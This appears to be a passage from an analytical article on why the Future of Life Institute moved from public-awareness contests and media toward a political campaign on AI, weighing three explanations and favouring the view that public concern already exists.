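One explanation is that FLI decided its older projects were too slow. Aguirre's "year or two" supports this, as does the lack of an award since 2024. The advertising budget is also much larger than the prizes in all three contests. But FLI has not abandoned the older work. The podcast continues, and in June 2026 FLI released Suzy Shepherd's *A Seat at the Table*.

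Another possibility is that the campaign is a later stage of the earlier projects, built on the audience they gathered. FLI's newsletter now has more than 70,000 subscribers, up from 40,000 in 2023, whom it could readily ask for a signature or a phone call. Otherwise, the campaign has little connection to the earlier projects. Its advertisements do not use characters or ideas from the contests, and its public faces are union leaders, clergy and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. FLI found these allies through politics, and the Inquirer describes the movement's wider turn to the public as a response to a recent surge of discontent with AI companies.

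A third explanation, that FLI and its allies no longer think awareness is the main obstacle, fits the evidence best. Aguirre co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate alliance of more than 50 organisations. One of its five programmes aims to develop messages "proven to move people from concern to action". That goal makes sense only if many people are already concerned, as the polls suggest they are. If so, another contest to explain superintelligence would probably add little, and FLI would do better to fund work that tells worried people which law to ask for and whom to ask.
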